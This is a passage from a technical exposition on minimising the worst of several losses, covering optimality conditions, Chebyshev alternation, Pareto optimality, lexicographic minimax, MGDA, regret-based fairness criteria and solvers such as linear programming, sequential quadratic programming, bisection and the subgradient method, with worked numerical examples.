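To see why, suppose that more than d + 1 multipliers are positive. Then there are numbers c_i, one for each of these losses and not all zero, with Σ c_i ∇f_i(w) = 0 and Σ c_i = 0, because these are d + 1 equations in more than d + 1 unknowns. Subtracting tc from p changes neither the weighted gradient nor the sum of the multipliers. Some c_i is positive, so as t increases from zero, one of the multipliers eventually reaches zero. We stop at the first t where this happens and repeat until at most d + 1 positive multipliers remain.

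When the losses are convex, some d + 1 of them have the same minimum worst loss as all N together. *On minimax optimization problems* (Drezner, 1982) gives a short proof. If the losses are also smooth and a minimum exists, the result follows from the multipliers. When only the losses with positive weights are kept, the same w and weights still satisfy the first-order condition, so by convexity w is still a minimum, with the same value.

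In the small example, d + 1 = 2, and the data points 0 and 5 alone give w = 2.5 and a worst loss of 6.25. Deleting the data point 1 changes neither value, but deleting 0 moves the minimum to w = 3 and lowers the worst loss to 4.

The smaller problem may have extra minimisers, though. For example, the maximum of the three losses 0, w − 1 and −w − 1 has its lowest value, 0, when w is between −1 and 1. The maximum of two of these losses has the same lowest value only if one of them is the constant loss, and then some points outside that interval also minimise it. If the smaller problem has only one minimiser, that point is also the minimiser of the full problem.

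Drezner also shows that the result requires convexity. One way to see this is with a single parameter and the losses

w²(w − 1)², (w² − 1)² and w²(w + 1)².

Any two of these losses are both zero at −1, 0 or 1, so every pair has a minimum worst loss of 0. No point makes all three zero, and the minimum worst loss for all three is 9/16, at w = 1/2 and w = −1/2. Even without convexity, each stationary point of the full problem is also a stationary point of the problem restricted to some d + 1 of the losses.

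When d exceeds N, as it often does for neural networks, the bound of d + 1 is larger than the number of losses, so all N losses may matter. For example, the smallest ball around the four corners of a regular tetrahedron touches all four, and removing any corner allows a smaller ball, even in a space of a hundred dimensions. At the other extreme, if the losses cannot be negative and some w brings them all to zero, then every gradient is zero at w, and putting all the weight on any single loss satisfies the condition.

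### Alternating errors

In Chebyshev fitting, the multipliers produce a pattern visible in a plot of the errors. *Chebyshev multivariate polynomial approximation and point reduction procedure* (2017) states Chebyshev's theorem that a polynomial of degree n minimises the largest error if and only if there are n + 2 points where the error reaches its largest size with alternating signs. Such a polynomial has d = n + 1 coefficients, so the number of points is again d + 1.

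For example, suppose we fit a line a + bt to the values of t² at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best line is the constant 1/2. Its errors, model minus target, are −1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and −1/2, so the largest in absolute value occur at −1, 0 and 1 and alternate in sign.

The loss at each point is the absolute error, and its gradient is (1, t) times the sign of the error. The three active gradients are (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1), and the multipliers are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

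If the error changed sign at most n times across the worst points, a polynomial of degree n could change sign in the same places and so match the error's sign at all of those points. Subtracting a small multiple of this polynomial from the error would reduce all the largest errors at once, so the fit could not be optimal.

In the example, positive and negative errors each have a total weight of 1/2. This is true whenever the model has a constant term, because that term contributes 1 or −1 to every gradient and the weighted contributions must cancel. *Chebyshev approximation for multivariate functions* (2015) uses this fact for functions of several variables, where the points have no natural order and "alternating" has no obvious meaning. The condition becomes that the convex hull of the vectors of basis functions at the points with the largest positive error intersects the convex hull of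 those at the points with the largest negative error. The line meets this condition because (1, 0) lies between (1, −1) and (1, 1).

Dolgopolik extends alternation to general losses by using the signs of determinants instead of the signs of errors. Each determinant is formed from d of the d + 1 active gradients, leaving out a different one each time. By Cramer's rule, these determinants are proportional to the multipliers, apart from a sign that flips from one determinant to the next. The multipliers are therefore all positive exactly when the determinants alternate in sign. In the example with minimum (0, −3), the determinants are 10, −10 and 10, which again gives three equal multipliers. If fewer than d + 1 gradients are enough, fixed vectors fill the empty places, and the determinants that leave out a fixed vector must be zero.

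The same paper proves that six forms of the first-order condition are equivalent for problems with constraints on w. Without constraints, they come down to three statements:

- no direction lowers F to first order (the forms with a linearised problem and with Lagrange multipliers for the constraints),
- zero lies in the hull of the active gradients (the forms with subdifferentials and with a penalty function), and
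- some group of at most d + 1 active gradients has a combination with positive weights that equals zero, where no smaller part of the group has one (the forms with alternation and with "cadres", from the French for frames).

### Networks with at most one hidden layer

*KKT-Based Optimality Conditions for Neural Network Approximation* (Peiris, Sukhorukova and Ugon, 2025) applies the epigraph form to small networks. The network approximates a function at N points T_i, with the aim of minimising the largest absolute error. Without a hidden layer, the output is σ(w · T_i + w_0), where σ is a fixed activation function. With one hidden layer, it is a weighted sum of such terms. Each absolute value becomes two constraints, one for each sign of the error, so there are 2N constraints. These are smooth as long as σ is smooth, which excludes ReLUs.

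Without a hidden layer, the KKT conditions require multipliers λ_i that sum to one and satisfy

Σ λ_i σ′_i (1, T_i) over positive errors = Σ λ_i σ′_i (1, T_i) over negative errors,

where both sums include only points with the largest absolute error and σ′_i is the slope of the activation function at point i. From the first row of this equation, Peiris and colleagues conclude that the multipliers for each sign add up to 0.5. They then state the condition as an intersection of two convex hulls, made of the vectors σ′_i (1, T_i) for each sign.

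That step is wrong in general. The first row makes the sums of λ_i σ′_i equal for the positive and negative errors, but the sums of λ_i need not be equal unless all the slopes are. Let σ be the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0.169, 0.6 and 0.631. At w = 1 and w_0 = 0, the errors are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, up to rounding, and the slopes are 0.197, 0.25 and 0.197. Solving the equations gives the positive errors a total weight of 0.56 and the negative error 0.44. The two hulls do not intersect, because the first entry is 0.197 for every vector in one and 0.25 for the only vector in the other.

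This point is nevertheless a sharp local minimum, because there are two parameters and three active losses, whose gradients are in general position and have positive multipliers. It is also global because, as the paper remarks, the problem is quasiconvex when there is no hidden layer and σ is increasing, meaning that the parameters that keep the worst loss below any given level form a convex set. The hull condition as printed would therefore rule out the best possible fit.

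At a minimum, zero lies in the convex hull of the signed gradients, which are the gradients of the output times the signs of the errors. This holds with or without a hidden layer. If there is no hidden layer and σ is increasing with a slope that is never zero, we can absorb the slopes into the weights of the convex combination. The condition is then that the hull of the inputs with the largest positive error meets the hull of those with the largest negative error, as for a linear model. In the example, 0 lies between −1 and 1.

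For such a network the condition is also sufficient. A better fit would have to lower the output at every input with the largest positive error and raise it at every input with the largest negative error. Because σ is increasing, w · T + w_0 would have to fall and rise at the same inputs. This change is a linear function of T plus a constant, so it would also be negative on all of one hull and positive on all of the other, which is impossible if the two hulls share a point.

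With a hidden layer, adding a constant term to the output would make the weights for each sign sum to 1/2, which would justify the condition that the hulls intersect. This condition is still necessary but in general not sufficient.

Peiris and colleagues also derive the optimality conditions for the sum of absolute errors, which is N times the average. Every point with a non-zero error has multiplier 1 in that case, but for the largest error, only the points that attain it can have non-zero multipliers.

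### A version that a program can test

A program almost never lands exactly on a kink, so it cannot test the condition using only the active losses. At w = 2.51 in the small example, only the loss on 0 is active, and its gradient of 5.02 makes the point look far from a minimum.

Chen and Kelley use a test that avoids this in their work on least squares with perturbed data. They replace the functions inside the objective by their linear approximations and ask how far the result can fall within a step of length one. For the worst loss, the same idea calls w approximately stationary with accuracy epsilon if

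F(w) − min over ‖s‖ ≤ 1 of max_i [f_i(w) + ∇f_i(w) · s] ≤ epsilon.

The problem of finding the best step s includes all N losses, so a loss only slightly below the maximum counts almost as much as an active one. The problem is convex even if the losses are not.

Sion's theorem, which allows the minimum over s and the maximum over weights to change places, turns this into an equivalent test on multipliers. It asks for non-negative weights p that sum to one and satisfy

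Σ p_i [F(w) − f_i(w)] + ‖Σ p_i ∇f_i(w)‖ ≤ epsilon.

The sum on the left measures how much weight is on losses below the maximum, and the norm measures how far the weighted gradient is from zero. When epsilon = 0, both must be zero, which is the exact condition. A program that already has a candidate p can evaluate the left-hand side directly. If the result is small enough, the test succeeds, even if p is not the best choice.

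For convex losses, passing the test limits how much the worst loss could still fall. The chain of inequalities that proved sufficiency now gives, for any u,

F(w) − F(u) ≤ Σ p_i [F(w) − f_i(w)] + ‖Σ p_i ∇f_i(w)‖ × ‖u − w‖.

The worst loss at w is therefore at most epsilon above its lowest value if a minimum lies within distance 1 of w. If the nearest minimum is at a distance D greater than 1, the bound is D times epsilon. For nonconvex losses, the test shows only that w nearly satisfies the first-order condition.

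At w = 2.51, the losses on 0 and 5 are 6.3001 and 6.2001, with gradients 5.02 and −4.98. Weights of 0.498 and 0.502 make the weighted sum of the gradients zero, and the remaining term is 0.502 × 0.1 = 0.0502. The actual gap between the worst loss at 2.51 and the minimum is 0.0501.

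## At the minimum, can any loss still be lowered without raising another?

When the losses are convex, no loss with a positive multiplier can be lowered from its value at the minimum of the worst loss without raising another. This is often said of every loss, but it can be false for those with a zero multiplier, even active ones.

### The exact trade-off

Suppose the losses are convex and w minimises the worst loss, with multipliers p from the first-order condition. As in the proof that this condition is sufficient, w then also minimises the weighted average of the losses with weights p, so any other point w′ satisfies

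Σ p_i f_i(w′) ≥ Σ p_i f_i(w).

If moving to w′ lowers a loss whose multiplier is positive, that loss's term in the sum goes down. The whole sum does not go down, so another term must go up. The loss in that term must also have a positive multiplier, because losses with multiplier zero contribute nothing to the sum.

The multipliers also determine the least that other losses must rise when one is lowered. In the small example, the losses on 0 and 5 each have multiplier 1/2, so lowering one raises the other by at least as much. Moving w from 2.5 to 2.4 lowers the loss on 0 by 0.49 and raises the loss on 5 by 0.51. If the multipliers were 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the first loss by 1 would raise the second by at least 9.

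A loss with multiplier zero may still be impossible to lower without raising another. The loss on 1 has multiplier zero, but lowering it requires moving w below 2.5, further from 5, which raises the loss on 5.

Without convexity, the trade-off holds only to first order. In any direction from w, the slopes of the losses, weighted by p, add up to zero. If one loss with a positive multiplier has a negative slope, another must have a positive slope. A longer move can escape this. Take a single parameter w and the losses

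f_1 = 1 − w and f_2 = 1 + w(w − 1)².

At w = 0 both losses equal 1 and their slopes are −1 and 1, so each multiplier is 1/2. This is a global minimum of F, because f_1 is above 1 to the left of zero and f_2 is never below 1 to the right. But moving to w = 1 lowers f_1 to 0 and leaves f_2 at 1. The first-order condition does not rule this out because it uses only the slopes at w = 0, and f_2 rises to about 1.15 before returning to 1.

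### A loss that can fall for free

Take a model with two parameters, u and v, and the convex losses

f_1 = 1 + u² and f_2 = u² + v².

The worst loss is never below 1, because f_1 is never below 1. It equals 1 whenever u = 0 and v is between −1 and 1, so all these points are minimisers. At u = 0, v = 0.5, f_1 is 1 and f_2 is 0.25. Changing v to 0 lowers f_2 to 0 and leaves f_1 at 1.

Here f_2 is inactive, but an active loss can also be lowered without raising the other. At u = 0, v = 1, both losses equal 1. Their gradients are (0, 0) and (0, 2), so the only possible multipliers are 1 for f_1 and 0 for f_2. Moving v to 0 lowers f_2 from 1 to 0 without raising f_1.

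### Weak and full Pareto optimality

Every minimiser of the worst loss is weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no change lowers all the losses at once. Such a change would also lower the largest loss, which is impossible at a minimum. This argument does not need convexity. The common description, that no loss can be lowered without raising another, defines Pareto optimality, a stronger condition that a minimiser need not satisfy.

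If the minimiser is unique, it is also Pareto optimal. A point that lowered one loss without raising any other would have a worst loss no higher than the minimiser's, so it would be a second minimiser.

Strict convexity guarantees that the minimiser is unique. A function is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph except at its ends. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, prove that when the losses are strictly convex, every weakly Pareto optimal choice is Pareto optimal. If a different point were at least as good on every loss, the midpoint between the two would be strictly better on all of them, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

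In the two-parameter example, f_1 does not depend on v, so it is not strictly convex. Strict convexity also often fails in models with more parameters than training examples, where some changes to the parameters leave every training loss unchanged.

In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) look for the classifier with the smallest worst loss among those that are fully Pareto optimal, where each loss belongs to a group of people. They describe this as avoiding "unnecessary harm", since no group's loss can then be lowered without raising another's. In the two-parameter example, only u = v = 0 qualifies.

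Minimising the average loss among the minimisers of F gives such a point, because if some loss could still fall without another rising, the average could fall too. Martinez and colleagues instead search over weighted averages of the group losses with positive weights. Any minimiser of such an average is Pareto optimal for the same reason.

They also state the converse for convex losses, that every Pareto optimal classifier minimises some average with all weights positive. This has exceptions at the ends of the Pareto optimal range. In the small example, every w from 0 to 5 is Pareto optimal, but w = 0 minimises a weighted average only if the data point 0 has all the weight. Positive weights can bring the minimiser as close to w = 0 as we like without reaching it.

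### Minimising the second-largest loss as well

With three or more losses, a model can be Pareto optimal and have the smallest possible worst loss, yet still have a needlessly high second-largest loss. Lexicographic minimax avoids this by minimising the largest loss, then minimising the second-largest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on. Each model's losses are sorted by size, so no particular loss has priority.

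The result is Pareto optimal, because lowering one loss without raising another would improve the sorted list. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed prove in *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) that a solution exists if the set of attainable loss vectors is closed and bounded. If the set is also convex, only one loss vector is optimal.

The usual algorithm solves N problems instead of one. Step k minimises the k-th largest loss while keeping the k − 1 largest at or below the values already found. These constraints are awkward because the second-largest of several convex functions need not be convex. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classifiers whose error rates on two groups are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The second-largest error is 0 for both. Choosing between them by tossing a coin gives expected errors of (0.25, 0.25), so the second-largest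 rises to 0.25.

Diana and colleagues constrain the sum of the k largest losses instead. This sum is the largest total of any set of k losses, so it is convex if the losses are. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of groups, but sorting the losses is enough to find the set with the largest total. When every step is exact, the solution is the same as before.

A more serious drawback is sensitivity to small errors. Diana and colleagues consider two classifiers with the following errors on three groups, where α is a small positive number.

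| | group 1 | group 2 | group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifier A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| classifier B | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
| equal mix of A and B | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The exact solution is A alone, since any use of B raises the largest error. But if the first step overestimates the smallest worst error by α, the second step selects the equal mix, because it lowers the second-largest error from 0.5 to 0.25. The smallest of the three errors then rises from 0 to 0.25, however small α is.

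In that example, an error tolerance far below α avoids the problem. Abernethy and colleagues construct a convex set for which no positive tolerance is small enough. Written as losses a, b and c, with a between 1 and 2 and the others between 0 and 1, it contains every triple that satisfies

(a − 1)c ≥ (1 − b)².

The lexicographic solution is (1, 1, 0). With any tolerance epsilon between 0 and 1, the algorithm may return (1 + epsilon², 1 − epsilon/2, 1/4), so c can be off by 1/4 however accurate the solver is. This provably cannot happen when the attainable loss vectors form a convex polytope, the convex hull of finitely many points.

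If a set does not have this instability, a single problem can approximate the whole sequence. The minimiser of the sum of exp(c f_i), where c is now a positive constant, approaches the lexicographic solution as c grows. Abernethy and colleagues show that each of the two largest losses exceeds its target by at most about (log N)/c. The remaining losses can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when the attainable loss vectors form a single line segment.

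### When are the losses equal?

At the minimum, all losses with positive multipliers are active and therefore equal. The others can be lower. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), training on the worst group loss should ideally end with the same loss for every group, provided the groups have equally noisy labels.

Two convex losses with the same lowest value must be equal at the minimum of the worst loss F. If one were larger there, that point would also minimise the larger loss. The larger loss would then be at the common lowest value, so the other could not be smaller.

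With three losses, having the same lowest value does not guarantee that the losses are equal at the minimum. Each loss in the small example can reach zero on its own, but at the minimum, w = 2.5, they are 6.25, 2.25 and 6.25. Making N losses equal means satisfying N − 1 equations with d parameters, so if N > d + 1, there is usually no point where they are all equal.

Two losses can also remain unequal because their lowest values differ. In the two-parameter example, f_1 = f_2 only when v is 1 or −1. Starting from u = v = 0, making the losses equal would raise f_2 from 0 to at least 1 without lowering f_1.

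Martinez and colleagues show that, in general, a model with equal losses is never better on any loss than a model that minimises the worst loss. The equal-loss model's common value is also its worst loss, so it is at least the smallest possible worst loss, and no loss in the minimax model exceeds that minimum. In their example, two groups have different amounts of noise, and moving from the minimax point to equal losses only harms the group that was better off. Diana and colleagues make the same objection to fairness rules that require equal error rates.

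### Pareto stationarity and MGDA

The first-order condition for the worst loss allows positive weights only on active losses. Dropping that restriction gives a weaker condition, that some weighted average of all N gradients is zero. A point that satisfies it is called Pareto stationary. Sampaio (2026) proves in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* that a point is Pareto stationary exactly when no direction lowers every loss to first order. For convex losses, Pareto stationarity is also equivalent to weak Pareto optimality and to minimising some weighted average of the losses.

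Every stationary point of the worst loss is therefore Pareto stationary, but few Pareto stationary points minimise the worst loss. In the small example, every w from 0 to 5 is Pareto stationary, because the gradients of the losses on 0 and 5 then have opposite signs or one of them is zero, but only w = 2.5 is stationary for F.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2012, searches for Pareto stationary points. At each step it

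- computes the gradients of all N losses,
- finds the shortest vector g in their convex hull, and
- moves w a short distance in direction −g.

This is the steepest descent direction for the worst loss, but computed from all the gradients instead of only the active ones. By the same argument as before, every loss falls at a rate of at least ‖g‖² in direction −g. The algorithm stops when g is zero.

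If we start the small example at w = −1, the gradients are −2, −4 and −12, and the shortest vector in their hull is −2. MGDA therefore follows the gradient of the loss on 0. With a step size of 0.1, each step brings w 20% closer to 0, where the worst loss is 25, four times the minimum. Starting from w = 0.5, MGDA does not move, although the worst loss is 20.25. Moving from there to the minimiser of the worst loss, w = 2.5, would raise the loss on 0 from 0.25 to 6.25, and MGDA only takes directions in which no loss rises to first order.

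The sizes of the losses do not affect MGDA's direction. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that MGDA maximises the smallest first-order decrease among the losses, minus a penalty on the length of the step. Adding 1,000 to one loss could make it the worst by far, but would leave every MGDA step the same. Hu and colleagues also prove that for smooth losses, the smallest ‖g‖ found in t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. This guarantees progress towards a Pareto stationary point, which may be anywhere from 0 to 5 in the small example.

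MGDA need not reach a Pareto optimal point. At u = 0, v = 0.5 in the two-parameter example, f_1 has zero gradient, so g is zero and the algorithm stops, although f_2 could still be lowered without raising any other loss. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces Pareto stationary points with the common description, as points where further improvement requires sacrificing some objective. It later notes that a Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal if all losses are strongly convex, which is a stronger requirement than strict convexity.

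Two opposite gradients are enough to make g zero, whatever the other gradients are. Hu and colleagues tested this with ten clients jointly training an image classifier while an attacker submitted a noisy, reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA gave the two opposing gradients weights near 1/2, so its steps were very short and training made little progress. Capping each gradient's weight led to much higher accuracy across the clients, although some steps then raised some clients' losses.

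Computing the gradients from random batches of data also biases g. The weights that produce g depend nonlinearly on the gradients, so noise in the gradients does not average out. Fernando and colleagues reduce this bias by keeping a running estimate of each loss's gradient and computing the weights from these estimates.

### Choosing a Pareto point by its loss ratios

We can pick out one Pareto point by specifying the ratios between the losses. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (Park, Vlaski and Hanzo, 2025) gives each loss f_i a positive factor r_i and minimises the largest r_i f_i. It looks for a weakly Pareto optimal point where all the products r_i f_i are equal. Any such point solves the problem, because a lower maximum would put every product below the common value and so lower every loss, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

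Their algorithm minimises the average loss subject to the products being equal. It keeps a weight for each loss, which it raises when that loss's product is above the average product and lowers when it is below. It then updates the parameters with a gradient step on the weighted losses plus a penalty for unequal products. Each step needs all N gradients but, unlike earlier methods for prescribed ratios, does not compare every pair of them.

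The guarantee has several conditions:

- the losses must be positive and differentiable,
- a weakly Pareto optimal point with exactly the chosen ratios must exist,
- the algorithm must converge, which Park and colleagues assume instead of proving, and
- the losses must be convex, since otherwise the limit may be only Pareto stationary.

The existence condition is a serious limitation for the ordinary worst loss, where all the factors equal 1. The algorithm then requires a point where all N losses are equal, and the small example has none. The factors 1/6.25, 1/2.25 and 1/6.25 are suitable, but finding them requires already knowing the losses at the solution.

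Park and colleagues tested the method on artificial losses with 100 parameters, each loss depending on the distance to a random point. As the number of losses grew, the method needed more steps, but the increase was much smaller than for the subgradient method. They drew the ratios at random, so these tests do not show how to choose ratios for a real problem.

### Losses with a high floor

Some losses stay high whatever the parameters are, for example because the labels in one group are noisy. Such a loss can determine the whole solution. In the small example, this happens when we add 20 to the loss on 1. Moving from w = 2.5 to the new minimum at w = 1 lowers the largest loss from 22.25 to 20, but raises the loss on 5 from 6.25 to 16.

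Whether that is a fault depends on what the losses measure. If the 20 is harm that people suffer, reducing the largest harm may be the whole point. If the 20 is measurement noise, the model gives up accuracy on the data point 5 because another measurement is unreliable.

In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) subtract from each loss its own minimum to get its regret, then minimise the largest regret. In the small example, this removes the added 20 and puts the solution back at w = 2.5.

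In their example, a model predicts a single number for two data sources. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared loss.

| | loss on constant source | loss on random source | worst loss | largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predict 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| predict 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

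The worst loss is lower at 0.6 than at 0.3, although 0.3 is much better for the constant source and almost as good for the random one. If any prediction were allowed, minimising the worst loss would give 0.5, the mean of the random source, and the constant source would not affect the result. Minimising the largest regret would give 0.3, halfway between the two sources' means.

Minimising the largest regret can also select a poor model. Agarwal and Zhang consider three models whose losses on two distributions are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5 + δ, 0.4), for a tiny δ. The lowest losses on the two distributions are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 + δ. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects the second model, although its loss is only δ lower than the third model's on the first distribution and 0.5 higher on the second. Minimising the worst loss selects the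 third model. The two criteria differ here because regret on the first distribution is measured against the first model's loss of 0, which that model achieves only by doing very badly on the second. Such a low minimum may also result from overfitting.

Minimising the largest regret requires knowing the minimum of each loss, which in principle means solving N extra training problems. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), where "excess risk" means regret, gives a method for this objective that uses random samples. With N distributions, one per loss, its optimisation error after t steps is proportional to √((log N)/t), up to logarithmic factors.

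Subtracting a minimum does not help if the losses have different scales. Han and colleagues instead compare relative improvements. For a baseline model w_0, such as one that predicts the same average for everyone, the relative improvement on loss i is

[f_i(w_0) − f_i(w)] / [f_i(w_0) − min f_i].

The relative improvement in a loss is its reduction from the baseline divided by the largest possible reduction. It is 0 at the baseline and 1 when the loss is as low as possible. The method maximises the smallest relative improvement across the losses. Changing the units of one loss multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, so the solution stays the same.

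One example uses age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. The loss for non-white workers can fall about ten times as far below the baseline as the loss for white workers can. Minimising the largest regret gives relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, so the predictions for white workers are worse than the baseline. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives 57% for both.

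In absolute terms, however, the change raises one group's loss by more than it lowers the other's. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the average loss falls by about 1.3 units among white workers and rises by 2.5 among non-white workers. Preferring the 57% solution therefore means caring about the share of the possible improvement that each group receives rather than the size of the improvement.

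Han and colleagues justify this choice with bargaining theory, in which players negotiate over outcomes and receive a fallback if they fail to agree. The groups are the players and the baseline is the fallback. With two groups, maximising the smallest relative improvement gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from 1975. Under standard conditions, it is the only solution that

- is Pareto optimal,
- treats the groups symmetrically,
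- does not depend on the units of each loss, and
- never harms a group when more models become available, as long as the baseline and the other group's best possible loss stay the same.

Minimising the worst loss or the largest regret also corresponds to a bargaining solution, but with different properties. Han and colleagues do not claim that any one criterion is best for every purpose.

If the baseline is one of the available models, no group ends up worse off than under the baseline. The baseline has a relative improvement of 0 for every group, so the best achievable minimum cannot be negative. Minimising the worst regret does not guarantee this, as the North Dakota example shows.

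Regret and relative improvement both lead back to a worst-loss problem. Maximising the smallest relative improvement is the same as minimising the largest value of

[f_i(w) − min f_i] / [f_i(w_0) − min f_i],

which is a shifted and rescaled version of f_i. Regret uses only the shift. Neither operation changes which points are Pareto optimal or whether a loss is convex, so the trade-off between losses with positive multipliers still holds. With three or more groups, the solution may again be only weakly Pareto optimal. Han and colleagues then use the lexicographic version, but leave open how to compute it efficiently.

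Relative improvement is hardest to estimate when some group can barely improve on the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero. Han and colleagues prove a finite-sample error bound that doubles when the smallest possible improvement is halved. In their income data, the possible improvements of the two groups often differed widely, by more than a factor of two in 26% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and input feature.

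## Which methods work when every loss can be evaluated at each step?

Standard solvers can minimise the worst loss if the problem is written in epigraph form, which means minimising a variable t subject to the constraint that no loss exceeds t. The shape of the losses determines which solver applies.

### Linear and quadratic programs

A linear program minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The epigraph form is a linear program when the losses are the absolute errors of a model that is linear in its parameters. For example, give the data 0, 1 and 5 the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and fit a line a + bx instead of a single number. The problem is to minimise t over a, b and t, subject to

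- −t ≤ a ≤ t,
- −t ≤ a + b − 1 ≤ t,
- −t ≤ a + 2b − 5 ≤ t.

The solution is a = −0.75, b = 2.5 and t = 0.75. The line runs 0.75 below the data at both ends and 0.75 above it in the middle. The least-squares line has the same slope but lies 0.25 higher, so its largest error is 1.

The solver also returns the multipliers, here 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which prove that no line does better. An absolute value is at least as large as the number itself and its negative. For any a and b, the weighted average of the three absolute errors is therefore at least

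−a/4 + (a + b − 1)/2 − (a + 2b − 5)/4 = 0.75,

and the largest error cannot be below the weighted average. Many solvers update a ceiling and a lower bound of this kind as they run, and stop when the two are close enough.

Interior-point methods approach the solution from inside the region the constraints allow, and their running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/epsilon. In 2021, Carmon and colleagues put one of the best theoretical running times at Nd + d^2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reading the data already takes time Nd, so the main obstacle is the d^2.5 term, which is about 30 million for a thousand parameters and 10^15 for a million. When N and d are large compared with 1/epsilon, Carmon and colleagues prefer first-order methods, which use only losses and gradients.

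For the hard-margin support vector machine, the limit on the length of w is not a linear constraint. We can avoid it by fixing the smallest margin at 1 and making w as short as possible:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for i = 1, ..., N.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Dividing the solution w by its length gives the unit vector that maximises the smallest margin, and that margin is 1/‖w‖. If no hyperplane through the origin separates the classes, no w satisfies the constraints.

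An equivalent problem, the dual, has one variable per example and uses the inputs only through their inner products x_i · x_j. It suits data with many more features than examples. However, N examples have N² inner products, or 10 billion for 100,000 examples. As with linear programs, a solver can stop when the values of the two problems are nearly equal.

### Sequential quadratic programming

If the losses are smooth but not linear, sequential quadratic programming solves a series of quadratic programs. At the current w, it replaces each loss by its tangent and looks for the step s that solves

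minimise t + ½ s · Hs over s and t, subject to f_i(w) + ∇f_i(w) · s ≤ t for every i.

H is the sum of the losses' matrices of second derivatives, each weighted by its current multiplier, as in the second-order condition. Solving each quadratic program gives a step and the new multipliers for the next H.

For example, the maximum of the losses x + 3y² and −x − y² is smallest at the origin. If we start at (0, 1) with equal multipliers, the first step goes to (2, 0) and the second to the origin, while the worst loss falls from 3 to 2 to 0. The method works even though the second loss curves downward, because H comes from the average of the two losses.

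Close to a well-behaved minimum, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Further away, a full step can raise F, so implementations shorten it when necessary. Each step requires all N losses and gradients, and H has d² entries, which is a trillion for a million parameters. Matsuda and Yamashita (2026), in *Adaptive Linesearch-Free Prox-Linear Method for Convex Composite Optimization*, note that second derivatives give a more accurate model, but that calculating them and solving the resulting problems can take a lot of computation.

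To decide when to stop, we can insert the multipliers into the earlier test for approximate stationarity.

### Bisection for a single neuron

Some nonconvex problems can still be solved globally. One example is fitting a single neuron with output σ(w · x_i + w_0), where σ is continuous and strictly increasing, to targets y_i so that the largest absolute error is as small as possible. Peiris, Roshchina and Sukhorukova (2021) prove in *Deep Learning with Nonsmooth Objectives* that this largest error is quasiconvex, so it can be minimised by bisection.

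To test whether an error of at most t is possible, we can invert σ:

σ⁻¹(y_i − t) ≤ w · x_i + w_0 ≤ σ⁻¹(y_i + t) for every i.

For fixed t, these are linear inequalities in w and w_0, so a linear-programming solver can decide whether they have a solution. If y_i + t or y_i − t is outside the range of σ, that side of the constraint either always holds or never does. Bisection starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound computed from any choice of parameters, then tests the midpoint as the value of t. If the inequalities have a solution, the midpoint becomes the new upper bound. Otherwise it becomes the new lower bound.

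For the logistic neuron with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0.169, 0.6 and 0.631, setting the parameters to zero gives an upper bound of 0.331. Three tests show that the levels 0.166 and 0.124 are possible and 0.083 is not, so the minimum lies between 0.083 and 0.124. Nineteen tests narrow the interval to less than a millionth, and the search can stop once the interval is narrow enough. Each test is a linear program with 2N inequalities and one more variable than there are input features, so N and d limit the method in the same way as before.

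Peiris and colleagues show that bisection still works for ReLUs, which are not strictly increasing, if the smallest or largest suitable input replaces the inverse. *Rational activation functions in neural networks with uniform based loss functions* (2021) describes bisection as simple and robust but less efficient than some alternatives.

With several neurons, the problem is generally no longer quasiconvex. Peiris and Sukhorukova tried fitting neurons one at a time, each to the error left by the previous ones. On 1,139 heart recordings labelled 0 or 1, the largest error was 0.3163 with one neuron, and adding more did not reduce it.

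### The subgradient method

When d is too large for these solvers, the subgradient method needs little more than the ability to evaluate the losses. From w_k it moves to

w_{k+1} = w_k − α_k g_k,

where α_k > 0 is a step size and g_k is any subgradient of F at w_k. The gradient of one active loss is enough, so a step requires N losses and one gradient. Memory use is also small, because the method does not need to store earlier points.

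A step may raise F, so the convergence proof follows the distance to a minimiser w* instead. Suppose the losses are convex, the starting point w_1 is at most R away from w*, and no subgradient is longer than G. Write F* for the minimum of F. Expanding the square gives

‖w_{k+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_k − w*‖² − 2α_k g_k · (w_k − w*) + α_k²‖g_k‖².

The subgradient inequality says that g_k · (w_k − w*) is at least F(w_k) − F*. Therefore

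‖w_{k+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_k − w*‖² − 2α_k [F(w_k) − F*] + α_k²G².

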